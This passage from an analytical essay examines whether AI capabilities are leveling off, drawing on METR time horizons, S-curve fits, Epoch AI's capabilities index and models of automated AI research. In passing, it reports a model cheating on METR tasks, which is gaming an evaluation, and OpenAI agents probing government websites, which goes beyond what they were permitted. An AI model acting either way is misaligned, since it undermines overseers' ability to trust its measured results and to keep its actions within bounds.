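| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Long reasoning before an answer, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

These rows describe different trends, and the reasoning methods of 2024 could stop producing gains while deep learning continues to improve. Someone who wants a single forecast still has to decide which trend matters, because the formula doesn't determine that. The 22% is best treated as a check on overconfidence, since it makes near-certainty that progress will stop within a year, or last another fifty, hard to justify without further evidence.

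### Better evidence than the shape of the curve

Knowing the limit removes most of the difficulty. If the ceiling in the first table had to be 100, perhaps because the market contained only 100 factories, the same five measurements would put the midpoint at around year 15. Engineers likewise used physics to estimate the limits on propellers and chip voltages. But the limit has to apply to the function people care about, not just to one design.

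Estimating how much of an input remains can also help predict when growth will slow. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and health officials can estimate how many are left. The remaining supply of oil was harder to estimate. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues note that forecasts of an imminent peak have kept failing, even though the amount of oil is finite. Higher prices and new drilling methods made more of it worth extracting, which increased the supply that forecasters were trying to count.

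Records of effort can give an earlier warning than records of output, because the effort needed for each advance can rise for years before progress slows. The long run of Moore's law shows that such records can't be used to date the slowdown. But they let forecasters ask how long the effort can keep growing instead of guessing the shape of a curve, and budgets and supplies offer some evidence on that. Chip companies needed about 7% more research each year, which a growing industry could afford for decades, but no industry can triple or quadruple its spending every year for nearly as long.

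## Have AI capabilities begun to level off?

By late November 2026, no broad measure of AI capability had leveled off. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was still rising at about the same rate as it had since late 2024, and METR still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check. The best-known argument for a plateau relies on an S-curve, but later models seem to have passed the curve's ceiling within months. The second half of 2026 is harder to judge, because METR's chart had run out of difficult tasks and AI companies were pausing some training and holding back some models.

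### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organization introduced the time horizon after finding that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. Most of the tasks involve software, from short ones such as looking up a fact to longer ones such as training a classifier.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the 228 tasks in the suite's January 2026 version. METR has software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks repeatedly without help, and a program scores each attempt as a success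 or a failure. For each model, METR fits this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the number of minutes the task takes a human. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, which equals 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. Such a model would succeed on 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks. Its horizon for 80% success would be about 24 minutes.

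| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the January release of the suite (METR, 2026). A later correction lowers recent values by up to 20%. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate for the years since 2019.

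### When a test runs out of hard tasks

The time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but any set of tasks has a longest task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Solving one more of those five raises a model's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

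The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR, where she works, more often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people. In January she had forecast a record of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

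In June METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. On a chart, the lowest would look like a plateau and the highest like a sharp acceleration.

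Any fixed set of tasks eventually has this problem. Suppose a model's horizon doubles every four months without fail, and β is 1 as in the example above. The table shows its scores on two tests, one made up of one-hour tasks and the other of 16-hour tasks:

| Month | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Score on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 5% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 27% | 0.7% |
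| 16 | 2 hours | 73% | 5% |
| 24 | 8 hours | 95% | 27% |
| 32 | 32 hours | 99% | 73% |

Between months 24 and 32, the model gains four points on the first test and 46 on the second. Someone who followed only the first test would conclude that progress had stopped, even though the horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

METR has since added longer tasks. On November 20 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the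 designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they can't show how fast models are improving on such tasks, if at all.

### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. This is the Wharton S-curve that Scott Alexander criticized. Its inflection point is June 6, 2025, more than five months before the last model was released. METR had reported that a logistic curve would reach its inflection point only far in the future.

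Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team measures error. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes, whereas METR's trend line minimizes the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for three models with horizons of 1, 10 and 100 minutes. The three errors count equally on a logarithmic scale. In minutes they are 0.2, 2 and 20, so the last counts 10,000 times as much as the first after squaring. Five of the 15 models came out in 2025, and those five largely determine Ge and colleagues' curve, which has three adjustable numbers.

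METR's margins of error are wider for longer horizons, so measuring errors in minutes gives the most weight to the most uncertain points. This method would make sense if METR knew every horizon to within the same number of minutes.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This difference is little evidence about which shape is right, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is almost indistinguishable from an exponential over this period. A logistic curve chosen to minimize squared error would therefore fit at least as well as the exponential even if the true trend were exponential.

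### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two parts, a base model and the reasoning methods that arrived with OpenAI's o1. Leaving out the constants, it is:

Time horizon = base × (1 + reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow their own S-curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for the base curve and June 6, 2026 for the reasoning curve. If this fit is right, improvements to base models began to slow shortly after o1 appeared, while reasoning kept the total growing.

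They support this with a theorem about several S-curves multiplied together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1 and an initial growth rate of 1. The k curves have inflection points spaced α apart, with α at least 2. Before the first inflection point, all k curves grow exponentially, so the exponential growth rate of their product is k times that of any one curve. Each curve contributes almost nothing to further growth soon after it passes its inflection point, and the product levels off once the last curve has passed its own.

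With three curves and α equal to 4, the inflection points fall at times 4, 8 and 12. Their product grows about 19,000-fold between times 2 and 6, 400-fold between 6 and 10, and 8-fold between 10 and 14. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress until the last inflection point, with a declining growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, the line would therefore flatten gradually long before the plateau. METR's series instead became steeper after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that because reasoning enters late as an additional factor, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

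The theorem also doesn't determine how many curves there are. If researchers add a new curve before the last one bends, growth continues. Ge and colleagues say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

In Ge and colleagues' results, the S-shaped version of this model seems to fit better, with an error of 204 compared with 2,875 for a version that uses two exponentials. But the exponential version reduces to METR's single exponential if reasoning has no effect, so it should fit at least as well as METR's curve, which had an error of 340. It could do worse only because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and then measured their errors in minutes. They acknowledge that comparing errors across such different methods is unfair.

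### What the next models did

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the single S-curve, with its inflection point in June 2025, implies a ceiling of twice that month's level. METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, from that August, which would put the ceiling between about two and seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, are above that range.

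METR had enlarged its task suite and changed its method by then, so these readings are not strictly comparable with the ones Ge and colleagues used. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 also extends down to 5.3 hours. Still, the two readings together make a ceiling of a few hours look very unlikely.

The two-part model is harder to test. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and flattens only afterward, so the readings from early 2026 don't count against it. By July, METR's suite could no longer measure the leading models reliably.

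In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. They did not offer a rigorous forecast of a plateau. They are right that such forecasts are fragile, since early data from an S-curve reveal little about its ceiling. But they also wrote that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and they gave the paper a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. A curve fitted mainly to five models is not enough evidence for that title.

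### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tests whether progress has sped up by comparing how well eight curves predict later results on four measures: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted the curves to the data up to a given date, measured their errors over the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

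On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best, with no sign of acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

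None of the eight curves was an S-curve, and most could show only steady or accelerating progress. But the winning pair of lines could have shown a slowdown if reasoning models had improved more slowly than earlier ones, so the result is evidence against a slowdown before April 2026. The result applies mainly to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI also notes that several things changed at about the same time, including how much compute models used to answer questions.

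Both Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth to reasoning methods. Epoch AI represents the effect of these methods as a steeper line, while Ge and colleagues represent it as the first half of an S-curve. The two shapes were hard to tell apart with data from before mid-2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can keep rising after old tests saturate, as long as newer, harder tests overlap with them. On its arbitrary scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

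In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The record rose by 16 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 15 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. It had risen by 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 in only slightly more time, but that period includes the one-time jump when reasoning models appeared. Progress was uneven across subjects. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

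By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index. OpenAI also tracks its own version of the index, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

High scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the blog thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted.

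The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also exaggerate the pace of improvement. He cites a rule of thumb that the horizon for 80% success doubles with every five points on the index. At 14 points a year, it would double about every four months. But company data on real research tasks put that horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

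Capabilities can keep improving even as their growth slows. According to iXBT, between March and the autumn the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. These figures don't come from a fixed test, and OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

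### What does a doubling mean?

Whether progress appears to slow also depends on how difficult each step of a measure is. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data from 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

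This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and for the strongest models their method gave nearly the same success curves as METR's. Their estimate of each model's ability, plotted without converting it to human time, matched METR's chart almost perfectly after rescaling. But they warn that difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, where METR's data ended. The time horizon will flatten if 100-hour tasks prove unexpectedly hard for AI, even if models keep improving as before, and it will rise sharply if those tasks prove only slightly harder than 30-hour ones.

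Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more general objection in *General capability*. He argues that claims that AI is "hitting the wall" or "improving exponentially" require a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. If he is right, even a perfect S-curve on one index could be a straight line on another, equally good index. Rankings are less vulnerable to this problem. Any sensible scale would show a complete halt, with no new model better than the old ones, and the new leaders of November 2026 suggest that no such halt had occurred.

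### Paused training and withheld models

A chart of released models can also flatten because companies stop training or releasing new ones. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week August pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

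The causes of an interruption in progress are hard to tell apart. The table illustrates this with an invented index that normally rises by 14 points a year but is interrupted after month 6. If companies have paused training or withheld models, they resume normal training and releases just after month 12. If research has become harder, the index continues to grow at a quarter of its old rate.

| Month | No interruption | Models withheld | Training paused | Research gets harder |
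|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 157 | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| 12 | 164 | 157 | 157 | 158.8 |
| 18 | 171 | 171 | 164 | 160.5 |

The last three columns differ by less than two points at month 12, and an S-curve fitted to any of them by then would bend around month 6. They diverge only later, depending on what caused the slowdown. If companies were withholding models, the index returns to its old trend once those models are released. If training was paused, the index resumes its old rate of growth but stays permanently behind the old trend. Growth stays slow only if research has become harder.

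The public record had no six-month gap of this kind in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 75 days after it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the old one on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). METR's chart can also have gaps because the organization has limited capacity and may skip some releases, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

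When companies withhold models, outsiders can miss an acceleration as well as a plateau. In November METR published an investigation of Anthropic that included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. It found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

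Anthropic's faster rise doesn't mean the whole industry sped up as much. Naam points out that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the leading models. Epoch AI's index of the best public models shows no comparable doubling of pace.

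## Can new methods or automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Diminishing returns slow a field down only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to offset them. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in their software also adds to the effort, so progress could speed up even while each step gets harder. Current estimates don't settle whether it would. A rough calculation from September 2026 put AI's help with its own research below the level that would sustain an acceleration, but replacing one input with another published estimate puts it above that level. New methods could also renew progress, as jets did for aircraft, but nobody can say when the next one will come.

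### The argument from other fields

From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* is an essay against the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on without limit. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every research field in history has reached diminishing returns.
2. AI is a research field like any other.
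3. AI research will therefore meet diminishing returns too, and self-improvement will not run away.

The author puts the chance of a runaway at "far less than 0.01%".

The claim about history is nearly right, since Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every field they measured. But the conclusion depends on how steeply returns diminish. Each doubling of chip density made the next about 15% harder. If the number of chip engineers had also doubled each time, each doubling would have taken only 57% as long as the one before, and progress would have sped up. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity made the next more than eight times as hard, so even if the number of researchers had doubled each time, each doubling would have taken more than four times as long as the one before.

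It is harder to judge whether AI is a field like any other. The author calls the belief that it is special "AI monotheism" and offers counterexamples. Many sciences produce tools, such as microscopes, that speed up their research, and products whose sales fund more of it. Companies and national economies also reinvest what they produce, but companies eventually run out of things they are good at, and the American economy grows by only about 2% a year.

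These comparisons miss an important difference. A developer can copy a trained AI model as soon as it has free chips, but a biologist still has to look through the microscope, and a company can't copy its best engineer. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also suggests that AI can escape the burden of knowledge that limits human researchers, because it can combine knowledge from many specialties. Both differences matter only if AI can do the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that write and edit entire files, so the essay's description of AI systems struggling with "menial cosmetic software changes" is out of date.

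The evidence also doesn't support a figure as low as 0.01%. By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has failed to happen in n similar and independent cases has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Justifying a chance below 0.01% would take evidence from about 10,000 separate research fields that are like AI in the respect that matters, and the essay mentions no field whose product could take over the research.

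The essay also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the computing power that different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If computing power grows exponentially, machines move through that bell curve at a steady speed, so the share of tasks they can do would follow an S-curve, with no sudden burst. This describes automation so far reasonably well, but it takes the growth of computing power as given, and the dispute is about whether AI could change its own rate of growth. The author ends by advising readers to trust future evidence over any such model.

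### Waiting for a new method

Skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus believe that language models alone will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If they are right, further progress depends on a new paradigm. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten grants this for the sake of argument and asks how long that paradigm would take to arrive.

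He applies Lindy's law to the time since the last breakthrough of each size. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the law implies a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, is 25% within about five years. He also expects companies to adopt the next method faster than the last, because much of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and companies now have the chips. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, developers would try the alternatives they already have.

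Such advances are irregularly spaced on Alexander's own list of landmarks. Deep learning comes 43 years after the previous entry, multi-layer networks in 1967. The next gaps are seven, five and two years, but they may be shorter only because he included smaller advances from recent times. Someone who applied his rule in 1976 would have expected the next landmark by 1985, with a 21% chance of waiting until 2010 or later.

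Other industries also had alternatives ready when an old method slowed down. Antibiotic companies turned from soil bacteria to genome-based screening in the 1990s, spent heavily on it and found almost nothing. Chip designers found many ways to make computing cheaper but never restored the old growth rate of single-task speed. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues conclude that predicting true paradigm shifts in AI is close to impossible. They are more confident about gradual additions to current models, such as longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training, because many researchers are already working on them.

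### When the software does the research

The formula for research from earlier sections shows what changes when AI replaces human researchers:

Growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and S the research effort. If a company has a fixed number of human researchers, S is constant and growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. The formula becomes:

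Growth rate of A = constant × A^(1−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. Since r is 1/β in this simple model, progress accelerates only when r is above 1. This is because doubling efficiency doubles the research force, so the next doubling comes sooner if it takes less than twice as much research.

The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took six:

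| Doubling | r = 1.4, fixed human staff | r = 1.4, AI researchers | r = 0.7, fixed human staff | r = 0.7, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 43.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 3.3 | 117 | 14.6 |

If r is 1.4, as estimated for computer vision, progress slows with a fixed human staff but accelerates with AI researchers, even though research gets harder at the same rate in both cases. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 33 months in the accelerating case, so something outside the formula would have to stop the acceleration.

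Progress can be fast at first even if it later slows. In a Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI systems that do research well enough to cut the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. Even with r at 0.7, the software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year. With r at 3, the next three doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and fewer than eight days. Doublings would keep getting faster until r fell as the software approached physical limits.

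### Eighteen times as many researchers

Genewein and colleagues compare this with the 18-fold rise in research effort that Moore's law required. The chip industry took more than four decades to expand its research that much, partly because people need years of training. A company with a capable AI researcher could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing more. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

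That growth rate includes a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending. If the budget stayed constant, their figures for hardware and algorithms would imply 4.5-fold growth a year, and the same expansion would take almost two years. AI research also seems to get harder much faster than chip research did. If r is 1.4 and efficiency triples every year, an 18-fold increase in effort would sustain that pace for less than four years, compared with 43 years for chips.

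Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison covers only the thinking part of research. Automated researchers would still have to run experiments, and copies of one model may duplicate each other's ideas more than people with different training do.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI can do only some of the work of research, the rest becomes a bottleneck. Jones models research as a set of tasks. In his model, a small improvement at the tasks machines already do speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of the budget. If a laboratory spends 20% of its money on machines, making them 1% more productive speeds up its research by 0.2%. As machines improve further, their share of the budget falls, because more of the money goes to tasks that only people can do.

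In Jones's model, the greatest possible speed-up, with machines that are infinitely good at their own tasks, is

(1 / (1 − a))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. When σ is zero, all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for computer programs.

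| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest speed-up, σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

A laboratory whose AI can do half the work can gain only modestly, however well the AI does that half. At 99%, the limit on the gain is so high that it hardly matters. The outcome depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

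*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 and a similar model to work out what a lasting acceleration would take. AI would have to keep taking over more of the tasks and also do more work per chip. Efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by the tasks that only people can do, while taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Progress can then accelerate even if people always keep some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

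Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), which is barely above the threshold. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that drew values from these intervals. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The forecast therefore depends more on the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress than on anything else in the model.

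The 49% figure leaves out two obstacles, because Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers and not the chips those researchers need for experiments or for training the next model.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Clever researchers can sometimes learn from one small experiment what others would need ten large ones to learn. If AI researchers could do this routinely, a shortage of chips for experiments would matter less. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how AI companies responded to prices for evidence of whether researchers and compute can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The easier it is to replace researchers with compute, the more compute per employee a company should buy in response.

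One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for compute. With research compute counted in the ordinary way, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so plenty of researchers could make up for scarce compute. The estimate fell to about zero when the study instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which require more compute as the models grow. That would mean that a million automated researchers achieve nothing extra without more large experiments.

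Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and every year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

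Experiments also take time. Suppose a company needs one month to design a new model and three months to train it. If automated researchers could design it instantly, the cycle would shorten only from four months to three. If they also doubled the efficiency of training, the run would take six weeks, unless the company used the gain to train a larger model. Eth and Davidson consider shorter training runs a plausible way around the problem.

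Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they pay off, as the Transformer seems to have done. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected ever more compute, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for other kinds of algorithms.

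### Research that is hard to score

AI systems learn best on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that much of AI research isn't this kind of task. Researchers study their data, build intuitions and gamble on large training runs. While building an open model called Tülu 3, for example, his team found that a small set of artificial instructions unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that a system optimizing a narrow score would make many such discoveries.

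If AI speeds up only the easily checked parts of research, progress could surge and then stall, following its own S-curve. If two steps in training each use 50 units of compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 units. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast.

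*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots that pick the low apples and leave the rest to people. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, whose competitors had by then made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive records. The Decoder reports that METR estimated from interviews that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% of improvement, mostly on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speedup is about 350 such steps, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimized code from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions. Their task was harder than the human average suggests, because that average includes the easy early gains, but the speedrun is also the kind of research that should suit AI best.

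### How much AI helped research in 2026

AI companies have published several measures of how much their systems help them. Most of the figures below come from Cunningham and colleagues' review, but the last comes from a chart in an OpenAI report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | Anthropic, from its staff's own estimates |
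| Productivity of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | METR survey of workers' own estimates |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold | Anthropic, self-reported |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Share of research compute used by internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, self-reported |
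| Spending on agents by the median researcher | From near zero in February to about $600 a day in late August | OpenAI, self-reported |

An agent budget of $600 a day is about $150,000 per working year, so OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful. Lambert had expected companies to be too short of chips to give AI researchers much of their compute. The 100-fold rise is some evidence against his prediction, although OpenAI didn't disclose the starting share. But spending is an input to research, and lines of code are a poor measure of its output. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools had made experienced open-source programmers slower.

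Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate to check whether AI already helped research enough to sustain an acceleration. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, which implies that 10% more research produces about 10% more efficiency. From past models, they estimated that gaining one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index takes about 15% more efficiency. To sustain the acceleration, a model that scores one point higher must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive.

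Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would strengthen their conclusion.

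The result is sensitive to the other inputs, though. The first row of this table is their calculation, and the rest vary its assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| AI has only doubled productivity | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 17% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
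| Efficiency and research effort both grow tenfold a year | 15% | 9% |

Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training combined is tenfold, so the fourth row is not far-fetched. The third row matters because the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them write in a METR (2026) note that the calibration is a rough first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

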